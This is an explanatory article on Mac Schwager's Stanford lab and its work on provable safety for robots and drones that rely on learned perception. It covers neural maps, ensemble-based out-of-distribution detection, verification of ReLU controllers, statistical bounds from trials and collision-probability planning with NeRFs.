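# Mac Schwager on safety guarantees for robots with learned perception

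## The problem as Schwager states it

Mac Schwager is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, where he directs the Multi-Robot Systems Lab, which works on drones, robot arms and self-driving vehicles. Much of the lab's research is on what can be proved about the safety of a robot that gets its map or position estimate from a model trained on images.

### From the camera to the motors

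In a robot with learned perception, a trained model turns camera images into a map of the surroundings or an estimate of where the robot is. A planner then picks a path through the map to the goal, and a controller turns the path into motor commands many times a second. Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues, with Schwager as last author, built a pipeline of this sort in *Splat-Nav* (2024).

Engineers have good mathematical tools for the later stages. Given a map and a model of how the robot moves, they can prove that a path stays, for example, 30 centimetres from every obstacle. But the proof covers only the obstacles in the map. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor that ends in a glass door, and the perception model leaves the door out because glass barely shows in the photographs. The planner then draws a path through the door, and the drone hits the glass even though the proof is correct. A bad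 position estimate can also cause a collision. If the drone is 40 centimetres to the left of where the estimate puts it, a 30-centimetre margin can't guarantee that it will avoid the obstacles.

A proof of this kind guarantees safety only if its stated assumptions are true. In *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps*, for example, Chen, Swann and colleagues (2025) claim safety "with respect to all Gaussian primitives in the scene", meaning everything in the map. All engineering proofs have conditions, but the condition here is awkward because it concerns the output of a trained model, and there is little theory for determining when that output is right.

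The lab repeatedly uses two kinds of learned map. *Safe Robot Autonomy in Interactive Open-World Environments* (2025), IEEE Toronto's announcement of a talk by former lab member Roya Firoozi, describes both as "high-fidelity digital twins" of real places, made from pictures taken from many viewpoints.

The older kind, the neural radiance field (NeRF), is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour. To draw one pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving most weight to dense points with nothing in front of them. A stretch of ray of length d through density σ blocks a fraction 1 − e^(−σd) of the light, so half a metre at a density of 2 per metre blocks about 63%. Training adjusts the network until the pixels it draws match the photographs. The training data don't include which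 points are solid, so the density is only fitted to make the pictures match, and a little density in empty air, or a hole in a blank white wall, may change the pictures very little.

A Gaussian splat map describes the scene with many fuzzy ellipsoids instead of a neural network. Each ellipsoid has a centre, a size along three axes, an orientation, a colour and an opacity that fades outward in a bell curve. The map is again fitted by matching photographs. It is easier for planners to use because each ellipsoid has a definite place and shape, so software can compute the robot's distance from it directly, whereas with a NeRF it must query the geometry point by point. The map can still be wrong about the room in the same ways as a NeRF.

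### "Put a box around deep networks"

Schwager explained the problem to a general audience in Stanford Engineering's *Mac Schwager* (2023), an episode of the podcast *The Future of Everything* released on 27 January. He told the host, Russ Altman, that safety is "the underlying sort of exclamation point at the end of all my research". He said that nobody can field a self-driving car without some deep learning, but that practice has run far ahead of "the theoretical framework we have for understanding when deep networks go wrong". He asked how to "put a box around deep networks", so that engineers can tell whether a network is behaving well or misbehaving.

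Schwager says the problem is hard because the failures are rare and strange. An error that occurs once in 100,000 images has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, so simple testing will probably miss it. As an example of a strange failure, Schwager described a self-driving fleet, without naming the company, whose cars kept stopping on a country road with no intersection or traffic, then driving on. Engineers compared the incidents and found a roadside billboard advertising attorneys, with a picture of a stop sign on it. The training data had included many real stop signs but no photographs of stop signs on billboards.

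The billboard is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the network's training data. Schwager called detecting such inputs "the primary job". A car cannot compare each new image with the training data because it has neither the room to store the data nor the time to search it. In the Stanford Engineering interview, Schwager described training several networks, "maybe five", to do the same task and watching for disagreement, and compared the networks to a human committee. Training pushes the networks toward the same answer on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers tend to differ.

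In a made-up example, five networks each estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The robot slows down and hands over to simpler software whenever the highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 1 metre.

| Scene | Five estimates | Spread | True distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 | No |
| Corridor full of smoke | 2.0, 6.5, 3.1, 8.8, 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.0 | Yes |
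| Glass door, wall behind it | 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | No |

In the smoke, the average estimate of 5 metres is badly wrong, but the spread of the estimates reveals the error. At the glass door, all five networks agree on the distance to the wall behind the glass, so the robot keeps flying at full speed when it is 2 metres from the door.

How often all five networks are wrong together depends on how many of their mistakes they share. If each were wrong on 1% of images, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together about once in ten billion images. But they normally learn from the same photographs. If half of each network's errors come from a gap in that common data, all five are wrong together on at least 0.5% of images, and the extra four networks help much less than they seemed to. This may well apply to Schwager's own story, since five networks trained only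 on stop signs that meant stop would quite possibly have agreed about the billboard. Schwager said in the podcast that disagreement "probably" indicates unfamiliar territory, which implies nothing about agreement.

### From a warning sign to a number

Later in 2023, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) treated the same question more carefully. Schwager was the last of the survey's fifteen authors. It reviews how robots use foundation models, which are large networks trained on internet-scale data, and separates uncertainty about one input from uncertainty about a whole deployment. A car can use the first kind when it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist ahead, by driving in a way that is safe for both. The second kind is an error rate over all the scenes a robot will meet, and it bears on whether to deploy the robot at all.

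Either sort of estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the outputs to which a model gives 95% confidence should be correct. Firoozi and colleagues think roboticists often overlook that when a company puts a bound on the probability that its car will collide, the public will take it as a bound on the rate of actual collisions. Bayesian methods, among which they count ensembles, do not necessarily provide such a bound, because their estimates depend on prior assumptions, and trusting them "may lead one astray". The 6.8-metre spread in the smoke is therefore a reason to slow down, but it is not yet a probability.

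The survey's authors suggest combining ensembles with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from fresh data. Suppose an engineer records the spread on 99 ordinary images, sorts the values and takes the 95th smallest as the alarm threshold. If the next image comes from the same source as the 99, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the networks look like inside. One of the lab's later papers, in the list on Stanford University's *Mac Schwager* page, has the title *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2025). (MPC, model predictive control, means replanning over a short horizon at every step.)

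Such a threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't help with the glass door, where the failure is a missed alarm, the kind of error that causes damage. Firoozi and colleagues list detection with guarantees on both error rates, from modest amounts of data, as an open research problem. They also describe how calibration can stop being valid because a robot's own actions change what its camera sees next. A car that brakes a little late ends up closer to the vehicle in front than any car in its training data, so its perception model has to work on images unlike those it was trained on.

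The survey calls for safety tests before deployment, after every update and during operation. Tests before deployment are harder for foundation models than for older software. The training data are so vast that a test scene may already be in them, the errors are hard to predict, and a program cannot easily grade an open-ended output such as a written plan. The survey also calls for tests of the whole robot, because a change to one component can interact with a foundation model in unexpected ways. During operation, a monitor should predict failures and switch to a fallback that keeps the robot safe. More than two years later, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a separate review with almost the same title, still lists inaccurate uncertainty estimates among the field's open safety problems, and finds the inaccuracy worse on robots that have to run compressed models on board.

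Schwager also belonged to a team that NASA funded to work on this problem in aircraft. According to NASA, Marco Pavone of Stanford led the project, which ran from August 2020 to August 2024. The team was one of five that shared $32.8 million, according to the University of New Mexico's *NASA Picks Oishi to Join Multi-Institutional Team* (2020). The team wrote on its project page, NASA University Leadership Initiative's *Safe Aviation Autonomy*, that present machine learning methods "remain poor at generalizing to unseen conditions and lack formal safety guarantees". It planned to verify perception and planning networks, to monitor them in flight and pass control to trusted software when they became uncertain, and to extend the assurances from single aircraft to fleets. The handover matters more for aircraft than for cars, since a car can often stop when its perception becomes uncertain.

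Schwager's later talks apply the same concern to newer models. In the abstract of a March 2025 talk, GRASP Lab's *Perception-Rich Robot Autonomy with Neural Environment Models* (2025), Schwager describes navigation in NeRFs and Gaussian splat maps, even while the robot is still training the map. This makes the condition in a conditional guarantee harder to meet, because the robot relies on an unfinished map. In a May version of the talk, Caltech's *Perception-Rich Robot Autonomy with 3D World Models* (2025), Schwager again spoke of "preserving safety, modularity, and interpretability". Modularity matters for proof because a guarantee can be stated in terms of a separate map, and a network that goes straight from image to motor command has no such component.

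The lab also trains networks of that second sort, and Schwager is open about their weaknesses. Duke Robotics' *How general are generalist robot policies?* is the abstract of a talk on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot motions. In it, Schwager says these models overfit the demonstrations used to tune them, producing "generalist" policies that "do not generalize very well". One of the lab's responses is a model that uses the images to track a task's progress, so that a stall can reveal a fault. Because it tracks progress, it could in principle catch a mistake shared by every network in an ensemble, but only after the mistake has begun to show.

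### Regulation and the crash record

Altman opened the podcast by asking whether people should be terrified of self-driving cars. Schwager said no, but added that there would be "a little bit of reason to be scared" if cars with the technology of the time suddenly filled the streets. Schwager counted on laws, rules and certification to prevent that, and expected self-driving cars to eventually become safer than human drivers.

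Schwager, who admitted to not remembering the statistic exactly, then said that self-driving cars had had twice as many accidents per mile as human drivers over several years on open roads, though they were less often legally at fault. Schwager guessed that the cars were so cautious that they confused the people around them.

Schwager said this in January 2023 and gave no source. The figure resembles one in Schoettle and Sivak's *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015), which found 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones, after correcting for unreported crashes. The study had only 11 self-driving crashes, in 1.2 million miles, nearly all of them Google's, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.5 to 16.3 and 3.5 to 4.7) overlapped. The self-driving car was not at fault in any of the 11 crashes, and eight were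 rear-end collisions, which fits Schwager's guess. If this was the source, Schwager was repeating a figure that was more than seven years old and had been based on weak evidence.

The best independent figures now suggest the opposite, at least for one company. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco (35%) and absent in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. If excessive caution once caused rear-end collisions,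 it no longer seems to at Waymo. The company's own count is more recent and more favourable still, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

Other companies' cars may be much worse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's automated driving did about four times worse than a human, by the company's own figures. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any company but Waymo, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. This is a problem for Schwager's reliance on regulation. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

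Waymo's results depend on counting crashes, which takes a great many miles. By the company's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about one every five million miles. At that rate, they would have about 0.25 such crashes in the 1.2 million miles of the 2015 study. A company with thousands of cars can accumulate enough miles, but a laboratory with a few drones needs another way to learn whether a controller is safe, preferably before flying it.

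## Checking a learned controller before it is used

One way to check a learned controller is to analyse its neural network directly. Joseph Vincent and Schwager introduced an algorithm for this in a 2021 conference paper, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. RPM works out exactly what a network does over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. A longer paper with the same main title (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) added an experiment with an aircraft that steers by camera, and a journal version of that paper followed (Vincent and Schwager, 2025).

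### Cutting a network into linear pieces

RPM works on networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a single formula, y = Cx + d, where x is the input and y is the output. Each neuron's on-off condition is then a linear inequality in x, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The network is therefore affine (linear plus a constant) on each of many polyhedra that fit together without gaps.

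A made-up system with one ReLU shows how this helps. A machine in state x moves to the next state x' = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 1). The ReLU is off when x is below 1, which gives x' = 0.5x, and on when x is above 1, which gives x' = 1.5x − 1. Two states map to themselves, 0 and 2. The slope at 0 is 0.5, so nearby states move closer to 0 at every step, while the slope at 2 is 1.5, so nearby states move away. Any state that starts below 2 settles at 0, and any that starts above 2 grows without limit. For example, 1.9 goes to 1.85, 1.78, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24 and 0.86 and then halves at every step, while 2.1 goes to 2.15, 2.23 and 2.34 and keeps growing.

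The two pieces of a one-neuron network are easy to find by hand. For a larger network, RPM runs the network on any starting input and records which neurons are on, which gives one inequality per neuron. Most of these inequalities are redundant, and RPM discards them by solving small optimisation problems called linear programs. Each remaining inequality defines a face of the polyhedron, with a neighbouring polyhedron on the other side. To cross a face, RPM switches the neurons whose on-off boundary lies along it. Switching a neuron changes the inputs to later layers, so other neurons may have to switch too, and Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that determines which ones. RPM adds each new neighbour to a list of polyhedra to explore and stops when the list is empty. It reaches every polyhedron because they all connect through shared faces.

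Once RPM has the pieces, exact reachable sets are fairly easy to compute. For a forward set, RPM applies each piece's formula to the part of the starting region inside that piece. In the example, starting points between 0.5 and 1 land between 0.25 and 0.5, and those between 1 and 1.5 land between 0.5 and 1.25, so the forward set of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 runs from 0.25 to 1.25. For a backward set, RPM solves each formula for the inputs that land in a target and keeps those inside that formula's piece.

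Backward sets can show where a system is stable. In the example, every state from −1 to 1 settles at 0. One backward step from that interval gives −2 to 1.33, and further steps move the upper end to 1.56, 1.70 and 1.80. After ten steps the upper end is at 1.98, and it approaches 2 without reaching it. Engineers call a set of states that all settle at the same point a region of attraction. Stopping early gives a region that is too small, but every state in it still settles at 0.

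Stopping early also saves time when a network fails the check. Vincent and Schwager tested four of the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, and none should advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. RPM found that two of the four could do so, taking 0.01 seconds for each, while three other methods took 0.7 to 6.7 seconds. It certified the other two in 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest of the other methods took.

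### The runway experiment

In the experiment closest to learned perception, a neural network steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, using images from a camera on the wing. Proving anything about this system requires knowing which image the camera will produce at each position, and physics gives no formula for that.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce the controller's input images. They collected 10,000 pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that another network cannot tell from the originals. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error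 and two extra numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. For the proof, they copied the generator's behaviour into a simpler ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons.

Vincent and Schwager modified these networks and chained three together. The first turns the aircraft's state into an image, the second turns the image into a steering command, and the third uses the state and command to compute the state a fifth of a second later. The chain is equivalent to a single ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs. They report that this network has 93,298 pieces for positions within 5 metres of the centreline and headings within 15 degrees of it, and that RPM took 44 hours to list them on a desktop computer with two processors. By their account, earlier methods for finding regions of attraction had handled systems of about a thousand pieces.

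They found two stable states and one unstable one, and worked backwards 51 steps (about ten seconds of taxiing) from each stable state. This gave two regions of attraction made up of 13,805 polyhedra. An aircraft that starts in either region never leaves it and converges to that region's stable state. Both regions lie within 5 metres of the centreline, and the runway's edges are 10 metres from it, so the modelled aircraft stays on the runway, but it may not reach the centreline. An aircraft can hold a steady position only if it points straight down the runway, so the two stable states are presumably at different distances from the centreline, and at most one can be on it.

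These results are exact for the three networks, but they apply to a real aircraft only if the image network is accurate. Katz and colleagues state that their own guarantees cover only the images their generator can make. To see how much that leaves out, they searched for the closest generated image to each training image. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. That is encouraging, but they compared against the same simulator pictures they had used for training, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because images from the ends of the range had visible flaws.

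Vincent and Schwager's image network is narrower still. It takes only the position and heading, so it produces exactly one image for each state, and their proof does not cover shadows, skid marks or worn paint. Katz and colleagues kept the extra inputs and used a cautious approximation instead of an exact method. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering in each, and showed that the aircraft would be near the centre within 16 seconds if it started anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees. Their result is less precise about the network but covers more images, so it is probably more useful for deciding whether the aircraft is safe. Neither approach solves the basic problem that, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes, there are still no established methods for modelling the range of images a real system might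 encounter.

The other limit is the number of pieces. A network with N neurons has 2^N on-off patterns, but most are impossible, and N^n is a better estimate of the number of pieces when the number of inputs, n, is small. For 300 neurons, that is 90,000 pieces with two inputs and about 2.4 trillion with five. The collision-avoidance test was manageable because it covered only a small part of the input space. The number of pieces also grows with the number of steps analyzed. A small learned model of an oscillator, with 40 neurons, had 248 pieces for one step and 33,946 for ten. The runway calculation took about 1.7 seconds per piece, so a network with ten times as many pieces would take 18 days at that rate. Even the shrunken runway image has 128 pixels, which is too many for a direct analysis of the image-to-steering network. The image network made the problem small enough to solve by reducing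 128 inputs to two, but it is also the weakest part of the proof.

### Bounds from repeated trials

If a network is too large to take apart, an engineer can still run the robot many times and count the failures. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, explain what such a count can prove. Suppose a robot fails k times in n independent trials, and the engineer accepts a chance δ of being wrong. The upper bound on the failure probability is the largest q that satisfies

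Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ, summing from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure probability is q. With no failures it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the lower bound on the success rate is δ^(1/n). For 50 successes in 50 trials and δ = 0.05, that is 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. A robot with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. One failure in the 50 trials lowers the bound to 90.9%.

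The formula doesn't depend on the robot, so it works for a network of any size, for any number of pixels, and for trials in a simulator or on hardware. But showing a high success rate takes many trials. Ten without a failure support a success rate of only 74.1%, and it takes about 300 to support 99% and 3,000 to support 99.9%. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is below the 0.21 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

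The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source, and that this source matches the conditions in which the robot will work. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager write that these assumptions "will never exactly hold in practice", because a simulator always differs from reality. They therefore loosen the bound. If the real failure probability is at most α higher than the simulated one, the engineer subtracts α from the bound, so with α = 5 percentage points the 94.2% becomes 89.2%. In simulations of a four-legged robot whose starting position varied more than the engineers had assumed, the loosened bounds held as often as promised, provided the change stayed within α. But the engineer has to supply α, which the researchers concede "may be challenging". For a robot with learned perception, α would have to cover the effect of every error in the simulator's images,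 which is much the same unknown as in the runway proof.

Choosing the best of several controllers also weakens the bound, since the winner may just have been lucky. If an engineer tests ten controllers and reports the best bound, the true confidence can be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. To restore it to 95%, the engineer must compute each bound at a higher confidence level, and 50 successes out of 50 then support a bound of 90.0%.

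Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real hardware in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, a collaboration with the Toyota Research Institute. A behaviour cloning policy is a controller that learns by imitating human demonstrations. Theirs used camera images to pick up a red cup and pour ice from it into a sink, and was trained with nothing else on the table. They ran it 50 times with other objects present, none of them red, and 50 times with another red object in view.

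| Setting | Successes | Success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects, none red | 38 of 50 | at least 64.1% |
| Another red object | 4 of 50 | at least 3.5% |

The researchers used a slightly tighter version of the bound, which adds a random number to the count of successes. Someone who had tested only the first setting could have claimed a 64% success rate with 95% confidence, but that claim would have been badly wrong once a red object appeared. The researchers had guessed correctly that red would matter, but such guesses are unreliable. In simulation they changed the colours in five other tasks. This hurt performance badly in two tasks and little in the other three, and they say it is not clear why.

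They state that the bounds are valid only for the environment where the trials were run, so they advise testing in the new setting. They also recommend fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions beforehand. Testing until the results look good violates the assumptions, as does testing through a sunset while the light changes.

### Drones that fly from camera to command

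The lab's end-to-end drone policies, which turn images directly into flight commands, have been tested in trials but have no guarantee. In *SOUS VIDE*, Low, Adang and colleagues (2024) built a simulator that combines a simple model of a drone's motion with a Gaussian splat map and renders up to 130 realistic images a second. An expert controller with access to the drone's true state flew many routes in the simulator, producing 100,000 to 300,000 examples for a network to imitate. The network takes in colour images, optical flow (the apparent motion between images) and inertial sensor readings, and sends thrust and rotation commands 20 times a second.

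In 105 experiments on real drones, Low and colleagues found the policies robust to 30% changes in mass, 40-metre-per-second gusts, 60% changes in brightness, moved or missing objects, and people moving through the camera's view. Testing so many disturbances left few trials for each. Even if all 105 flights had succeeded and their conditions had been drawn at random from one fixed mix, the lower bound on the success rate would be 97.2% for that mix as a whole and much lower for any single condition, such as strong wind.

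The simulator could supply far more trials. Three thousand ten-second flights need 600,000 images, which take about 77 minutes to render at full speed. If none of the flights failed, they would support a 99.9% success rate inside the simulator. The main uncertainty would then be the difference between the splat map and the real room. RPM is less promising here because it needs a ReLU network to produce the images, and the simulator renders them from Gaussian splats instead.

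Later policies also take instructions in words. *SINGER* (2025), by Maximilian Adang, JunEn Low, Ola Shorinwa and Schwager, presents a policy that learned from synthetic flights in splat maps. According to *π, But Make It Fly* (2026), it runs on board by first processing each image with a model that relates words to parts of the picture. In *GRaD-Nav++* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues, with Schwager as last author, trained a comparable policy by reinforcement learning, also in a splat simulator. They call its navigation "reliable", based on trials. Free-form instructions make a statistical bound harder to obtain, since the trials would have to sample the requests people will make as well as the rooms the drone will fly in.

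## Collision probabilities from a neural map

If a drone plans its route through a separate map, an engineer can try to compute the collision risk from that map before takeoff. *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World* (Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeRF-Nav, the lab's first planner for NeRFs. NeRF-Nav used the map to discourage collisions but did not limit their probability.

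A NeRF's density gives the chance, per metre of travel, that a ray of light stops. Adamkiewicz and colleagues assume that this is a good proxy for the chance that a solid body hits something, and represent the drone as a grid of points. A point that moves 5 centimetres through a density of 0.2 per metre has about a 1% chance of a collision. The sum of these chances over all the points is an upper bound on the chance that any of them hits something. NeRF-Nav adds this sum to a penalty for control effort (how hard the motors have to work) and gradually shifts the path's waypoints to lower the total.

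Because the sum is only a penalty, the planner can accept a risky shortcut if the detour would take enough effort. The sum also depends on how many points the engineer uses to represent the drone. Doubling the number of points roughly doubles the sum, although the drone is no more likely to crash. In the journal version, Adamkiewicz and colleagues (2022) mention a chance constraint as an alternative, but say it would require more sophisticated optimisation.

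They tested NeRF-Nav only in simulation. They trained NeRFs on pictures rendered from 3D models of a playground, a church and Stonehenge, then checked the planned paths against the models. In the playground, the penalty fell as the drone's true overlap with the model fell, and the final path had no overlap. This is some evidence that density shows where obstacles are, at least in rendered scenes. But the planner was slow, taking about 20 seconds for a first plan and another 2 for each update, while the simulated drone moved in steps of a tenth of a second.

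### A random cloud of particles

Chen, Culbertson and Schwager (2023) replaced the penalty with a chance constraint in *CATNIPS* (Collision Avoidance Through Neural Implicit Probabilistic Scenes). They published the journal version in 2024.

Their main idea is to read the NeRF as a description of a random cloud of particles, called a Poisson point process. The cloud has an intensity λ at each place, which is the expected number of particles per unit of volume. The number of particles in a region B follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the integral of λ over B, and the numbers in regions that don't overlap are independent. The probability that B contains no particles is

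P(B is empty) = exp(−∫ λ(x) dx), integrating over B.

A region with 0.05 expected particles is therefore empty with probability 95.1%, and one with 3 expected particles is empty with probability 5.0%.

The same exponential gives the share of light that passes through a NeRF, and Chen and colleagues prove that the match is exact under certain assumptions. They extend one pixel into a thin pyramid that runs from the camera into the scene, and cut it into slices. Any particle in a slice blocks the light. Since the slices don't overlap, the chance that light gets through all of them is the product of the chances that each is empty. As the slices get thinner, this product becomes the exponential of an integral along the ray. The pixel takes the colour of the first particle the ray meets, and its average colour over all possible clouds matches the formula a NeRF uses to draw a pixel. The NeRF's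 density is then the cloud's intensity multiplied by a constant.

The proof assumes that colour does not vary over distances of about a pixel. To convert density into intensity, the authors also assume that the intensity is smooth at that scale, which is about 1.4 millimetres in their example of a 2-metre scene. They admit that these assumptions are "unlikely to hold exactly in practice", but found them close enough in their experiments. They also assume that no two camera rays in the training data cross, because the two pyramids could require different densities at the crossing. Rays are infinitely thin, so exact crossings almost never happen.

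These assumptions probably matter little at the size of a drone. A larger gap is that the proof concerns how a NeRF renders images, and real obstacles need not behave like a random cloud of particles. Training only makes the rendered images match the photographs, and from one viewpoint a solid grey wall gives the same pixel as a black haze that blocks half the light from a white wall behind it. Photographs from other angles rule out some of these alternatives, but training doesn't check that places with a 5% chance of containing a particle are solid 5% of the time. The assumption that separate regions are independent is also doubtful in a real room. If the map puts one end of a wall 10 centimetres too far back, the rest is probably misplaced too. Only tests can establish whether the probabilities are calibrated.

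### How much overlap to allow

A NeRF puts at least a little density almost everywhere, including in empty air. If one tiny particle inside the drone counted as a collision, hardly any position would be safe. Chen and colleagues therefore let the drone overlap with the particles by up to a chosen volume. If N particles fit into that volume, the position is safe when the drone's body contains N or fewer:

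P(safe) = e^(−Λ) Σ Λⁱ / i!, summing from i = 0 to N.

Here Λ is the expected number of particles inside the drone. The software finds it by integrating the NeRF's density over the drone's body and dividing by the cross-sectional area of one particle. The chance constraint requires P(safe) to be at least some threshold, such as 95%. Suppose the allowance has room for three particles. A position with Λ = 1 is safe with probability 98.1%, which meets a 95% threshold but not a 99% one. With Λ = 2 the probability is 85.7%, which meets neither threshold.

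The engineer also has to choose a particle size. Chen and colleagues base theirs on the image resolution, with a cross-section of 10⁻⁸ square metres (one pixel) and a depth of 20 millimetres, which gives a volume of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ cubic metres. They say the result is relatively insensitive to the cross-section, because N and Λ change by the same factor. This is true of the approximate boundary between safe and unsafe positions, but not of the probabilities near it. If the expected overlap is 80% of the allowance, a position is safe with probability 79% when the allowance is 5 particles, 95% when it is 50, and practically 100% when it is 500.

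Their tests included an allowance of 10⁻⁶, in units scaled to the scene. If the particles had the size given above in the same units, 5,000 of them would fit within this allowance. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% would then lower the permitted average overlap by only about 1%. The chance constraint would act almost like a simple limit on the total density inside the drone, and the choice of percentage would hardly affect the path.

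### From unsafe positions to a path

CATNIPS works out in advance which positions fail the constraint, so that it can find a path quickly. It divides the scene into small cubes (voxels), 150 along each side in the main tests, and computes the expected number of particles in each. For each cube, it then adds up the expected numbers for all the cubes the drone could touch if its centre were anywhere in that first cube. It treats the drone as the smallest sphere that contains it, so the answer holds for every orientation. Both steps overestimate Λ, so the result is conservative. The cubes whose probability of safety is below the threshold form the probabilistically unsafe robot region, or PURR.

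The calculation can undercount the particles in a cube, because the software reads the density only at the cube's corners and interpolates between them, which can miss density in the middle. The theorem that positions outside the PURR are safe includes an allowance for this error. In practice, Chen and colleagues set the allowance to zero. Zero is exact if the NeRF stores its density on a matching grid. For other NeRFs, they rely on their tests, in which the size of the cubes did not affect whether the constraint held.

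The shortest-path algorithm A* then finds a route from the start to the goal through the free cubes. This route is full of right-angled turns, so the software uses it only as a guide. It grows a box around each straight stretch until every face touches an unsafe cube, then fits a chain of smooth Bézier curves through the boxes. A set of control points determines the shape of each curve, and the curve stays within the smallest convex region containing them, so if all of them are in one box, the whole curve is too. The constraint therefore holds everywhere along the path, including between waypoints, provided the drone follows the path accurately.

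On a laptop, building the PURR took about 1.1 seconds and each plan then took about 0.3 seconds, so the planner can update a path about three times a second if the map isn't changing.

### Each point or the whole flight

The constraint applies to each position separately. Chen and colleagues emphasise in Remark 3 that a 95% threshold does not mean that 95% of trajectories will be free of unsafe points. Suppose the engineer allows no overlap, and a path passes through 20 positions far enough apart that the drone occupies a separate region of space at each. If each position is clear with probability 0.95, then by independence all 20 are clear with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The path satisfies the constraint at all 20 positions, yet under the model the drone has a 64% chance of hitting something. For all 20 to be clear with probability 0.95, each would have to be clear with probability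 0.9974.

The *CATNIPS* project page calls it "a guaranteed safe robot planning pipeline", which is easy to misread as a promise about whole flights. On most paths the gap should be smaller than in the example, because a drone spends much of its time far from obstacles, where the probability of safety is well above the threshold. But the theorem does not limit how many positions on a path can be close to the threshold.

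### The tests and their reference surfaces

Chen and colleagues planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal points, arranged around a circle, in each of three scenes. Stonehenge was synthetic, while Statues and Flightroom were real places that they had recorded with a phone. They tried thresholds of 95% and 99%, grids with 100, 150 and 200 cubes per side, and three overlap allowances:

| Allowed overlap (scaled units) | Share of the drone in Stonehenge | Share of the drone in the real scenes |
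|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% | 4% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3% | 0.8% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The loosest setting allows 13% of the drone's body to overlap a stone, which would be a crash, so it relies on the caution built into the PURR to keep the drone clear of obstacles. For every combination of settings, the share of points within the allowed overlap was higher than the threshold. The theorem does not cover whole trajectories, but the threshold roughly held for them too. At a 95% threshold, about 95% of trajectories tended to stay within the allowed overlap throughout.

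NeRF-Nav did worse in the same scenes. At all three penalty weights tested, some of its paths went through the reference surface, and its paths were also the longest. A simpler method used the same path planner as CATNIPS but treated every place above a fixed density as solid. It could do about as well as CATNIPS, but the right cutoff varied between scenes. A cutoff of 10⁴ gave reasonable results in Stonehenge but unsafe paths in the two real scenes. CATNIPS worked in all three with the same settings, which is a practical advantage even if its percentages are not exact.

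How far these results apply to real rooms depends on the surfaces the authors measured against. For Stonehenge they had the 3D model that defines the scene. For Statues and Flightroom they also report distances to a "ground-truth mesh", but don't explain how they made it. In *Splat-Nav*, which uses scenes with the same names, Chen and colleagues write that "no ground-truth mesh exists" for the real-world scenes, and that a standard reconstruction from the photographs was poor. The earlier reference surfaces may have come from the same photographs as the NeRFs, or even from the NeRFs themselves. In that case, an obstacle missing from the map could also have been missing from the reference, and the tests would not have counted a path through it as a collision. The Stonehenge results don't have this problem, but all 100 paths there share the errors of one map, so they provide much less evidence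 about maps in general than 100 separate scenes would.

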